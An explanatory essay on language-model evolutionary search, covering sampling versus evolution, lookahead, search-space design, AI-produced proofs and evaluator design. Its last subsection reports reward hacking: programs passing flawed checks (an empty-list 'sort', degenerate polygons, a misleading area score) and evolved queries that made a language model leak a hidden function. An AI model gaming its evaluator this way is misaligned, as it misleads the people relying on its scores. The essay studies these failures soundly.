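Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, recorded 40 runs of 200 rounds each for three evolutionary systems on five tasks, then worked out how well every combination of run length and number of runs would have done. No single balance between longer runs and more runs was always best. On a task about scheduling requests to language models on a group of servers, with a limit of about 800 programs, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On a task about planning data transfers, EvoX came last of the three when each system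 had one run and first when each had 40. Comparisons based on a single run, such as the one with ShinkaEvolve, can therefore rank systems in the wrong order.

Pirazzini and Lange (2026) compared such splits directly in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. Least squares, the standard way to fit a formula to data, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The researchers used ShinkaEvolve to look for programs that do this faster for particular kinds of data. A program that was not accurate enough on some test cases still received a score, which rose with the number of cases it solved, so a promising but faulty idea could survive long enough for later edits to repair it.

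One experiment divided a budget of 200 programs into one, two, five or ten evolutionary runs, or 200 independent samples. On one task, the single run of 200 produced the best program, which was 1.15 times as fast as the best independent sample. It was also 1.23 times as fast as the best program from two runs of 100, so the two shorter runs did worse than independent sampling. Run length alone can't explain that order, and luck probably accounts for some of it. On the other task, all the evolutionary splits did about equally well, with one run and ten runs slightly ahead. The single run's best program was 1.16 times as fast as the best independent sample.

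Independent sampling also needed a good start. The 200 samples in these comparisons began from an advanced method and a detailed task description. When Pirazzini and Lange supplied only a basic program and less information, sampling never improved on that program in either task.

Selection can also operate on whole runs. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well. They simulated starting 12 runs with different set-ups, then keeping five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three-quarters. The combined length of these runs equals that of five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of hill climbing.

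### When building on earlier programs pays

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the computation each method uses. Most comparisons give each method the same number of programs, but an evolutionary proposal takes more computation than an independent sample because the model has to read earlier programs as well as the task description. In a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They found that one evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples.

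They then gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that had cheated the evaluator. Testing three systems on five tasks gave 15 comparisons. In 12 of them, evolution's advantage was at most 5%, and in one of those 12, sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution was ahead by 23 to 28%.

| Task | Cost of one proposal, in samples | Evolution's score divided by sampling's | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
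|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| Scheduling model requests | 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

When all methods score close to the same ceiling, a gap of a few percent can reflect a large difference in difficulty. AlphaEvolve broke the record for packing 26 circles by raising the sum of the radii by less than 0.1%. Two of the three evolutionary systems beat sampling by 4% on that problem, so sampling had reached only about 2.5. Doubling the number of samples had stopped helping.

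Whether cumulative selection is more efficient than independent sampling also depends on how strong the proposing model is. Suppose a strong model includes each of five improvements in half of its programs, independently of the others. All five then appear together about once in 32 samples. Cumulative selection needs only about ten proposals, but if each takes as much compute as six samples, the total is equivalent to 60 samples, so independent sampling is more efficient. With a weak model that finds each improvement once in 100 tries, cumulative selection takes the equivalent of 3,000 samples, while independent sampling needs 10 billion.

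This fits the broad pattern of results. FunSearch needed evolution when it used a small model with almost no information about the problem, while Gideoni and colleagues found little benefit with a much stronger model. The circle-packing results are consistent with this. Sampling from GPT-5 mini, the small model in the token study, stalled at about 2.5, while sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632. The prompts and other conditions also differed, so the model may not account for the whole gap. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again found a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem. Their tests of a third model on the other tasks showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.

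Problems also differ in how many successive improvements they allow. Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to a "long improvement path", on which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, a program written from scratch was usually almost as good as an edited one. A similar difference may explain why most versions of Smith's scientific agent failed to beat independent sampling at finding DNA patterns. If the model can write a nearly optimal program in one attempt, cumulative selection can add little.

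Comparisons on small budgets can understate the benefit of selection over long runs. The token study could compare the methods only up to the cost of its 8,000 independent samples, which covered about a fifth of the evolutionary programs. At that point the evolutionary scores were still rising while sampling had mostly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds. FunSearch's runs were hundreds of times longer than any run on the $20 budget of the nine-problem comparison.

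When independent sampling does nearly as well with the same resources, cumulative selection among programs cannot be the main reason for the success, and more of it comes from what the model learned in training. But some cumulative selection may still happen inside each program. Even an independently sampled program for circle packing can contain a numerical optimizer that adjusts the circles thousands of times, with each adjustment starting from the last.

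FunSearch's greedy skeleton did not allow such an inner search on cap sets and admissible sets, so improvements could accumulate only from one program to the next. That may be another reason why turning evolution off worsened FunSearch's results more than would be expected from Gideoni and colleagues' findings. Evolution can still help when programs have an inner search, however. AlphaEvolve's matrix programs used gradient descent as their inner search, and their results still got worse without evolution.

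## Lookahead, and where it may enter the process

A search that progresses by keeping what works may still use foresight somewhere in the process. A process uses *lookahead* when it chooses an action by first predicting where that action and the ones after it would lead. This requires a model, which is anything that can stand in for the real situation and yield a prediction, such as a timetable, a simulator or a mental picture. The process must consult the model before acting, and a different prediction must be able to change its choice. The *depth* of the lookahead is the number of successive steps the prediction covers.

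Suppose a delivery driver turns left at a junction and arrives early. If the driver always turns left, the choice was a habit that happened to be a good guess. If the driver turned left because that road had been faster on nine of the last ten mornings, the choice relied on a memory of past scores. If the company once sent one van each way and kept the faster route, the choice came from selection. The choice involved lookahead only if the driver worked out that the right-hand road leads to a bridge that would be jammed by the time the van got there.

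All four drivers turn left, but they would respond differently to news. If the radio reports that a tree has just blocked the left-hand road for the first time, the driver who predicts turns right. The drivers who go by habit, past times or the company's route still turn left.

Let v be the value of an outcome, m(a) the outcome that a model predicts for action a, and w(a) the outcome that actually follows. Lookahead picks the action with the highest v(m(a)) and carries out only that one. Selection carries out several actions and keeps the one with the highest v(w(a)). The failures therefore happen in the model under lookahead and in the world under selection.

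An edit can be highly sighted, in Simonton's sense, without lookahead. If training has made helpful edits more probable, the language model may write one without first predicting the edit's effect.

### Dennett's creatures and Demski's missile

*Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test", which sorts living things by how they carry out their tests. At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, which adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test actions internally and try only the better ones in the world. They are named for Karl Popper's remark that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", quoted in a blog post by Kerr (2006). Gregorian creatures add social tools, above all language.

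AlphaEvolve combines features from every floor of this tower. Georgiev and colleagues describe its outer loop as mimicking natural selection, and the loop drops a bad program only after actually evaluating it. The language model also reads the scores of earlier programs and can repeat what worked, much as a Skinnerian animal does. If the model weighs several edits before writing one, it is doing something Popperian. Its knowledge of programming came from text that people wrote for each other.

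*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection processes from control processes, which helps explain when lookahead matters. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on each, and only its final output counts. A control process follows a single path, and each decision changes which options remain. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it cannot try several routes and then choose the best.

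Evolutionary search is selection in this sense. Thousands of failed programs cost money, but they do not make the final program worse. A missile that turns the wrong way may never get back on course, so it benefits much more from predicting the effect of a turn.

Demski adds that a good selection process includes some control. Every test uses computing power that the search cannot get back, so deciding what to test next resembles steering. If tests needed no computing power, the search could check every candidate and would need no skill in choosing. If a test needed infinite computing power, the search would have to output one untested candidate and rely entirely on having chosen it well. AlphaEvolve's evaluations range from seconds to around 100 hours of computing, so predicting the effect of an edit is far more useful on some problems than on others.

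### The loop, the proposer and the evolved program

Lookahead in the outer loop would mean choosing parents by how good their descendants are likely to become. Demski mentions estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a model of where good candidates lie. When a search can run only a few tests, it could use such a model to plan which ones would reveal the most. AlphaEvolve's database does not look ahead. Novikov and colleagues describe it as balancing improvements to the best programs against keeping a variety of others, and both aims depend on programs that already exist.

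The loop comes closest to prediction when it runs easy tests before hard ones. A poor result on a small case predicts a poor result on a large one, so the loop saves money by skipping the hard tests for programs that fail the easy ones. But this prediction is about the program as it stands, not what later edits could make of it, so a program that fails the easy tests gets no credit even if one edit would make it excellent.

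Lookahead is more likely to occur in the proposer. In the image classifier example, the model's reply predicts that a larger network will learn more complex features, and increases the number of processing blocks from three to six. It also replaces the optimizer, on the grounds that the new one is "generally a better choice".

Only the argument for more blocks includes a prediction of what a change would do to this program. The argument for the new optimizer is based on that optimizer's general record, which is a memory of past scores. The reply also contains no alternative edits, so it doesn't show that the prediction determined the choice. The model may have chosen a familiar change and then explained it.

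The program that found the 48-multiplication method contains similar reasoning in its comments, which are notes in the code for human readers. According to one, smaller starting numbers should "encourage finding low-rank solutions", meaning methods with fewer multiplications. The next line reads "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", yet the code below it shrinks the numbers to a fifth. Probably one edit made them even smaller, a later edit raised them again, and both edits' comments stayed in the code. If so, comments can carry expectations from one round to another. Both comments describe the effect of a single change, so their depth is one.

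A reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers, can draft an edit, work through what the code would do, find a flaw and start again, all within a single proposal. If it abandons the draft because of the predicted flaw, that is lookahead by the definition above. The written working is only weak evidence of this, because Smith found that stating predictions before each change did not improve the results. A coding agent that runs its drafts before submitting one is different, because it learns from real trials.

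The outer loop also limits how far any plan can extend. Suppose the model plans to add a data structure that will slow the program down at first and improve it two edits later. The evaluator scores the slower program as it stands. The model doesn't control which program the loop draws next, and on its next call it has only what is in the prompt. The plan therefore has to fit into one edit, or its unfinished stages have to survive on scores that don't reflect their purpose. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file, which lets more of a plan fit into one edit.

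When an evolved program tries huge numbers of packings and returns only the best, its inner search is selection, though it may seem to be looking ahead. A list of circle positions in a computer's memory is already a packing, and checking it establishes a fact about that packing. For a mathematical object of this kind, m(a) and w(a) are the same, so the search is selection even if the program never returns the packings that fail.

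Gradient descent, which the matrix programs used, is closer to lookahead. It uses a formula to calculate how the error would change if each number moved slightly, without trying each change. The calculation is reliable only for very small steps, so it looks only one step ahead. An evolved program could look much further ahead, such as by simulating an opponent's replies in a game. AlphaEvolve's set-up allows this, but the evaluator would select such a program only if its predictions raised the score.

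### The data-centre scheduler

Google's scheduling rule is a harder test for the definition, because its evaluator was a model of something else. Google's data centres run jobs on machines with limited processor capacity and memory. A machine that has run out of one may still have plenty of the other, which no job can then use. The aim is to place jobs so that less capacity is stranded this way.

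Borg, the software that assigns the jobs, first finds the machines with enough room and then ranks them. Starting from the rule already in use, an early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a new ranking rule. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and, other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c and m are equal. The rule therefore favours machines where the job takes a small share of each resource and roughly the same share of both.

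For example, suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to A because its score is higher, and A still has 4 gigabytes for every free core. On B, the job would have left 2 cores and 56 gigabytes, so one more job like it would use up the cores and leave 48 gigabytes unusable.

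The rule uses only information about the current job and one machine, with no forecast of later jobs, yet it preserves room for them, much as FunSearch's bin-packing rules did. It acquired this tendency through selection. Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate rule in a simulator of Google's data centres, using records of past workloads and capacity, then tested the chosen rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed the rule everywhere, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

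Inside the simulator, this was ordinary selection, in which many rules ran and the better ones became parents. The real data centres did not have to run the thousands of bad rules. They received one new rule, which Google chose because the simulator had predicted the results of a long series of placements. This meets every condition for lookahead, even though neither the outer loop nor the finished rule predicts anything. The foresight came from the whole system and depended on the people who had built the simulator.

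Whether a trial counts as lookahead thus depends on which events count as the real ones. Almost any test of a program could count, since it is also a forecast of how the program will do later, but some forecasts require more assumptions than others. FunSearch's bin-packing evaluator used one distribution of item sizes to represent all future items, and the Weibull rule failed badly on other distributions. AlphaEvolve timed its matrix kernels on real chips, so its test relied only on later matrices having similar shapes. The score of a cap set requires no assumption about the future, because the set's size doesn't change.

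### Is planning only selection inside a model?

The scheduler example suggests that planning may be only selection in which failures have smaller consequences. Dennett's tower supports this, since creatures on every floor generate options and test them. *Control vs Selection*, an online essay that builds on Demski's, gives the example of someone who compares several blueprints but builds only one house. Similarly, a chess program tries out many moves in its memory but can make only one in the real game. Demski observes that search of this kind is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

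The comparison is right about much of planning, but it leaves out the model. Selection in the world works even if nobody understands why an option fails, while selection in a model works only if the model predicts the failures that would occur in the world. Demski writes, "The search can only do as well as its model can tell it". For example, an architect whose drawings ignore the soil can compare a thousand blueprints and still choose a house that will sink.

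Some planning doesn't involve trying out alternatives. A guided missile can track its target with a simple model and calculate its course from a formula, which, as Demski points out, would make it a planner that doesn't search. A traveller can likewise work back from a noon flight to a departure time without considering every bus. Selecting among options in a model is therefore a common way to plan, but prediction is what makes it planning, and either a search or a formula can supply the prediction.

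### Valleys and misleading scores

Lacking lookahead slows a search most when changes help only in combination. Two changes that each appear in one of every 100 proposals, but help only together, take about 10,000 proposals to find. If each raised the score alone, the search would need about 150, with 50 to find one of them and 100 to find the other. Three changes that help only together take about a million.

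Programs are full of small valleys like this. In AlphaEvolve's worked example, the prompt includes a warning that if the model refers to a new setting, it must also add that setting to the program. The code crashes if the setting is missing, and adding a setting that no code uses has no effect. A programmer writes both parts together without thinking of it as a plan, and a language model usually does too. If the model includes the second change in half of the proposals that contain the first, the pair appears about once in 200 tries, not many more than the 150 needed without a valley. Whether the model predicts the crash or has seen the two parts together many times, it crosses the valley in one edit.

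For wider valleys, a different remedy is to keep programs that are not the best. Suppose the search stores a program with only one of the two changes, despite its lower score, and uses it as the parent in one round out of ten. One of the changes turns up after about 50 tries. The other then takes about 1,000 more, because only a tenth of the rounds start from the stored program. The total of about 1,050 tries is far more than 150 but far fewer than 10,000.

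Islands and groups sorted by features both give such programs time to improve, because the programs do not have to compete with the best one in the whole population. In the search for quantum codes, the ancestry of one campaign's best program included an edit that lowered the score by 4%, followed by one that raised it by 40%. Strict hill climbing would have rejected the first edit. However, the second edit might have worked just as well on the earlier program, so the drop in score may not have been necessary.

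Storing varied candidates helps keep the search going when every nearby change lowers the score, but it doesn't show which of those changes will lead to something better. Joel Lehman, who later worked on evolution with language models, and Kenneth Stanley argued in 2011 that the score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, which favoured those that drove into dead ends separated from the exit by a wall. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending somewhere that earlier robots had not. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a way out in 39 of 40 runs, while the version that rewarded closeness to the exit found one in 3.

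A robot with a map could have planned a route away from the exit and around the wall. But Lehman and Stanley's wider argument also applies to planners. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, and people recognize them only afterwards. For example, nobody developed vacuum tubes to build computers. If no available model can predict which steps will matter, choosing them by lookahead works no better than choosing them by score.

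Novelty search's advantage in the maze depended on there being few places to go. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into open space, and the advantage nearly disappeared. The space of all programs is far more open than that maze. AlphaEvolve follows the score while keeping some variety, which is a sensible compromise, and its records show that scores often lead to useful results, though they may not on every problem. Its sequences of +1s and −1s stalled at 380 terms out of a possible 1,160, perhaps because getting further requires changing early terms that had worked well until then.

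### Proofs, where partial credit is scarce

A search also needs a score to follow, and an unfinished proof has no obvious one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. A packing that falls short of the record is still valid and has a known score, but a proof with one false step may be nearly complete or beyond repair, and its length doesn't show which. Even a finished proof takes a lot of work to check when it is written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an attempt at ten research problems, describes correctness as hard to establish without expert review.

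Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, removes part of the difficulty. It reports errors and lists the statements that remain to be proved. Once it accepts a lemma, or intermediate result, that lemma stays proved, so a search can accumulate progress. But Lean does not show whether a lemma brings the search closer to proving the theorem. A person or a program still has to use lookahead to choose lemmas by where they would lead.

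AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialized prover, makes this choice with an explicit search. Its network suggests steps and estimates how far each resulting position is from a finished proof, and a tree search extends the promising branches. AlphaEvolve's outer loop makes no such estimate. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) introduced a collection of formalized research problems and tested on them a version of AlphaProof that used only the tree search, without the extra training on each problem that the full system can do.

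The newer AlphaProof Nexus relies on general-purpose language models instead, and three of AlphaEvolve's developers worked on it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved nine of the 353 open Paul Erdős problems it was applied to. In its basic form, several agents work independently, each writing Lean proofs and revising them in response to errors. The full form adds an evolutionary algorithm and calls on AlphaProof. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the simplest version also proved all nine without the evolutionary algorithm, though at a higher cost on the hardest.

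Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) removed more structure in *h1*. Their system gives one language model a Lean file to edit and returns the errors after every change. When the model submits a proof that fails the final check, the next round starts from a summary of what it has proved and what went wrong. The system has no population, no imposed plan and no scoring of unfinished proofs. On five of the open Erdős problems, it did better for its cost than the full AlphaProof Nexus running on the same language model. With a stronger model, it settled eight of 236 other problems listed as open.

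The successful attempts involved much trial and error, with the longest running to 1,123 rounds of reflection or 95 hours of work. Extending one attempt was often more efficient than starting several new ones, which suggests that the model was building on its earlier work rather than just guessing repeatedly. But the model decided what to keep and what to try next, whereas an evolutionary search would have used scores. Moalla and colleagues report that it changed approach without being told to. Some of these decisions probably involved lookahead, but an experiment on the surrounding system cannot show how many.

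The best-known proofs of 2026 came from models that reasoned in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model generated the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The Lean proofs came last, so they confirmed the arguments but cannot have guided the search for them.

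OpenAI says the text the model needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to be the cost per problem. Willison also notes that the company did not say how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. The number of failures matters for judging the role of selection, because solving ten problems out of ten would show that the model can direct its reasoning very well, whereas success on ten out of a thousand may owe more to repeated attempts and a check at the end.

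On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs concern the *permanent* of a table of numbers, which is the better-known determinant without the minus signs. They establish that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as compressing the computation in some way and then using diagonalization, a classic technique for constructing an object that differs from everything on a list.

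Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with discovering the result, writing the 70-page paper and producing some 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped improve the presentation. This establishes that the model supplied the argument, but not whether it used one long line of reasoning, many parallel attempts, or a mixture. The proof's structure suggests that reasoning played a large role, because the compression is useful only for the diagonalization that follows it, and no score would have rewarded the compression alone. A model could still have reached that combination by trying and discarding many others.

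Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a clearer case of planning. A team of agents translated Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of the theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens of text. They followed an explicit plan with three main sub-theorems. The plan stayed close to Wiles's argument, so the agents knew in advance that its main stages led to the theorem.

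Reasoning has also begun to produce algorithms, the kind of result AlphaEvolve searches for. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a way to compute minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The previous best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows without limit but stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. An evaluator that timed programs could not have detected the improvement, because only a proof can establish it.

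## What people decide beforehand: search space and evaluator

Before a search starts, people decide which candidates it can produce and what makes one candidate better than another. Both decisions require foresight. Someone who writes a greedy skeleton for cap sets expects a good ranking of the vectors to lead to large sets, and someone who writes a score expects programs with higher scores to be more useful. Gideoni and colleagues found that such choices affected the results more than the search method did. They also note that experts make these choices and the search usually does not change them. If they are right, people supply much of the foresight that the outer loop lacks.

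### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which seems to support this view. Every method that tests candidates one after another without repeating any does equally well after the same number of tests, when averaged over all possible ways of scoring the candidates. This includes methods that climb hills, evolve a population or pick at random.

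For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring either 0 or 1, and all eight possible assignments of scores are equally likely. One method tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Both find a 1 within two tests in six of the eight cases. Adapting to A's score doesn't help the second method, because that score carries no information about the other two.

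So no method beats random guessing on every problem, and a method that does well on one must suit it in some way. Some methods can still do better than others on the problems people care about. Almost all the assignments of scores to candidates in the average have no pattern and can only be described by listing every candidate with its score, but real scores come from short evaluators. If the score is the number of links in a network, for example, adding a link changes it by one. Similar networks therefore have similar scores, and hill climbing relies on this.

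The theorem also doesn't show where a good fit between method and problem comes from. It may come from the person who wrote the skeleton, from the model's training, or from a general preference for short programs, which suits many mathematical problems without anyone having thought about a particular one. To find out how much people contribute, researchers have to change the set-up and compare the results.

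### Changing the search space

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried using FunSearch without its skeleton to build the full symmetric admissible set for length 15. The model had to write a program that output the whole ordered list of vectors, rather than a priority function, and the greedy construction then went through that list. None of the five runs found the full set, and their sets were smaller on average than those from the complete system, which found the full set in two of five runs.

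Both versions can in principle produce the same sets, because any ordering of the vectors corresponds to some priority function. The skeleton only made it easier for the model to write a program that produces a good set. A rule about a single vector is short and still ranks every vector after a small edit, whereas a program that has to produce the whole list can go wrong in more ways.

Gideoni and colleagues instead enlarged the search space for the *uncertainty inequality*, a problem from the AlphaEvolve white paper. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Neither may be positive at zero. For each, you find the distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, then multiply the two distances. The problem is to find the lower limit of this product, which is greater than zero. Any function that meets the conditions gives an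 upper bound on that limit, so smaller values are better.

Earlier mathematicians had built their functions from four terms, each a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, and had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept the four terms and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both simple sampling methods. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms, with polynomials of degree up to 28. The largest polynomial's leading coefficient is normally 2^28, or about 268 million, which causes rounding errors, so they rescaled every polynomial to have a leading coefficient of 1. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and the two sampling methods all reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search with four terms had.

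The people who made this change did not need to know which coefficients would work, and the search later found them. They could be sure that the best possible value would not get worse, because the eight-term functions include all the four-term ones, and they had good reason to expect it to improve.

Gideoni and colleagues also shrank some search spaces. When they limited each of the 26 circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at the same sum of radii, 2.514. Good packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13 and reach nearly 2.636. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, they allowed only functions with ten steps, and all the methods stopped at 0.3824 instead of about 0.381.

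The three methods already did about equally well on these problems, so the problems favour the conclusion that the search space sets the limit. But on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, all three fell far short of AlphaEvolve's arrangement even though they could have produced it. A good search space is therefore necessary for a good result but, on some problems, far from sufficient.

### Hints

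People can also influence the search through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known sum of radii, recommends circles of different sizes with the larger ones towards the middle, and names optimizers from a software library. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt, and all three runs reached the sum that its developers had reported. When the prompt contained little more than the task, one of three runs reached it. If the prompts made no difference, a gap this large in favour of the hints would still occur 20% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the hints helped.

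The same advice did not help the simpler methods. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 when it used ShinkaEvolve's prompt, and sequential sampling's fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after seeing which mistakes their system made. In an earlier experiment, they had given independent sampling a function that calculates the best radii for any set of centres, so the model had to choose only the centres. With this help, 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve.

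Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve expert advice on how to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points. They suspected that 112 were possible, because the best known number had doubled from 28 to 56 between the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues studied the earlier constructions and told AlphaEvolve to expect a nearly fourfold symmetry, possibly off-centre, with most points near the edge. It found 112 points after a few days. They don't report a run without the advice, so we can't tell how much it helped. But they write that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem than for those who weren't.

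Beck and colleagues found the opposite on circle packing. When they removed both the advice and the starting program, leaving only the form of the required function and the evaluator's code, their hill-climbing method reached the same best sum as before. On Erdős's problem, removing the starting program made the results much worse.

In the problem on sums and differences of sets, the starting program searched only small numbers, so Beck and colleagues tried a run without it. They also used another model, allowed more time, and added a note that the known solution has tens of thousands of numbers spread over a range of hundreds of thousands to millions. The score rose from 1.1095 to about 1.147. Measured from the trivial score of 1, the gain rose from 69% to 93% of AlphaEvolve's. Because the run changed several things at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

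Hints seem to help most when they supply an idea the model would not have proposed by itself. Numerical optimizers are common in published code, so a model may well try one on a packing problem without a hint. It is less likely to predict that the best known set of whole numbers for another problem extends into the millions.

A stronger model might therefore need fewer hints, and might also choose the formulation. AlphaEvolve already does part of this when it rewrites a search program or evolves the instructions in its own prompt, and the models that proved major conjectures in 2026 did so without an expert's skeleton to fill in. Letting a model widen the search space is also fairly safe. If it had proposed eight terms instead of four for the uncertainty inequality, the evaluator would still have measured the same two distances, and a bad proposal would only have wasted money. Letting it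 rewrite the evaluator is riskier, because the evaluator is the only part of the loop that represents what people want.

### What a score has to provide

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems, leaves it to the mathematician to design evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpret the constructions and supply the proofs. A usable score has to be automatic, practical to compute, graded rather than pass/fail, and accurate, and it is hard to meet all four requirements.

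The loop needs thousands or millions of scores, so a person cannot assign them, and each one has to be quick to compute. In IBM's search for quantum error-correcting codes, Cruz-Benito and colleagues could calculate a code's number of logical qubits within seconds. Estimating its distance, which measures protection against errors, took up to a minute, and calculating the distance exactly took about ten minutes. Doing the exact calculation for all 200,000 codes they screened, one after another, would have taken nearly four years.

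A graded score improves as a candidate gets closer to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so they added up the squared differences between each pair's axis distance and 2, and had the search reduce the total. If they had counted touching pairs instead, a near miss would have scored no better than a wide gap. In two hours the total fell to around 10^-23, small enough to serve as the starting point for a rigorous proof. Mathematicians had already solved this case, using months of computing.

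Making a score graded can make it less accurate. Nearly parallel cylinders can come close together very far out, where rounding errors are large, and an evaluator might wrongly count this as contact. Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by requiring every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

### How selection finds the gaps

Selection will favor programs that raise the score without serving its purpose, even if nothing in the system is looking for them. Suppose one edit in 1,000 makes a program better and adds 1 point, while one edit in 500 exploits a mistake in the evaluator and adds 5 points. The second kind will probably turn up first. The program that contains it gets a higher score, so it becomes a parent, and later edits that exploit the mistake more fully raise the score further.

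*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, describes a case from before language models. Researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs software through random edits, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. GenProg makes its edits at random, so it could not have targeted this weakness in the tests. Selection kept the program because it passed, as it would have kept a real repair.

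In AlphaEvolve the variants come from a language model, which might detect a flaw in the evaluator, especially if the prompt includes the evaluator's code. The result usually doesn't show whether this happened. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code that checked its answers. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal, and the search found degenerate shapes that passed. Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to penalize very short sides. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at equal distances from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

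A subtler mistake arose in a problem about networks. The edge density of a network is the share of pairs of points that are linked, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are linked. The problem, which mathematicians have already solved, is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve supply 100 networks, plotted each one by its two densities, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller was better.

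AlphaEvolve then achieved a smaller area than the true answer allows. The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it. A large network with an edge density of 1/2 can be free of triangles, and at 2/3 the lowest triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. The search had spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The networks were all valid, and on an open problem the score would have looked like a discovery. The researchers noticed the mistake only because they knew the correct answer.

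Georgiev and colleagues also used a language model as part of the scoring in their function-guessing game. The evolved programs could pay to question a cheap model that had been given a hidden function and instructed not to reveal it. Some wordings of the questions led the model to repeat the function in its reply, for example while discussing whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. Eventually, the best programs were those that extracted the function fastest.

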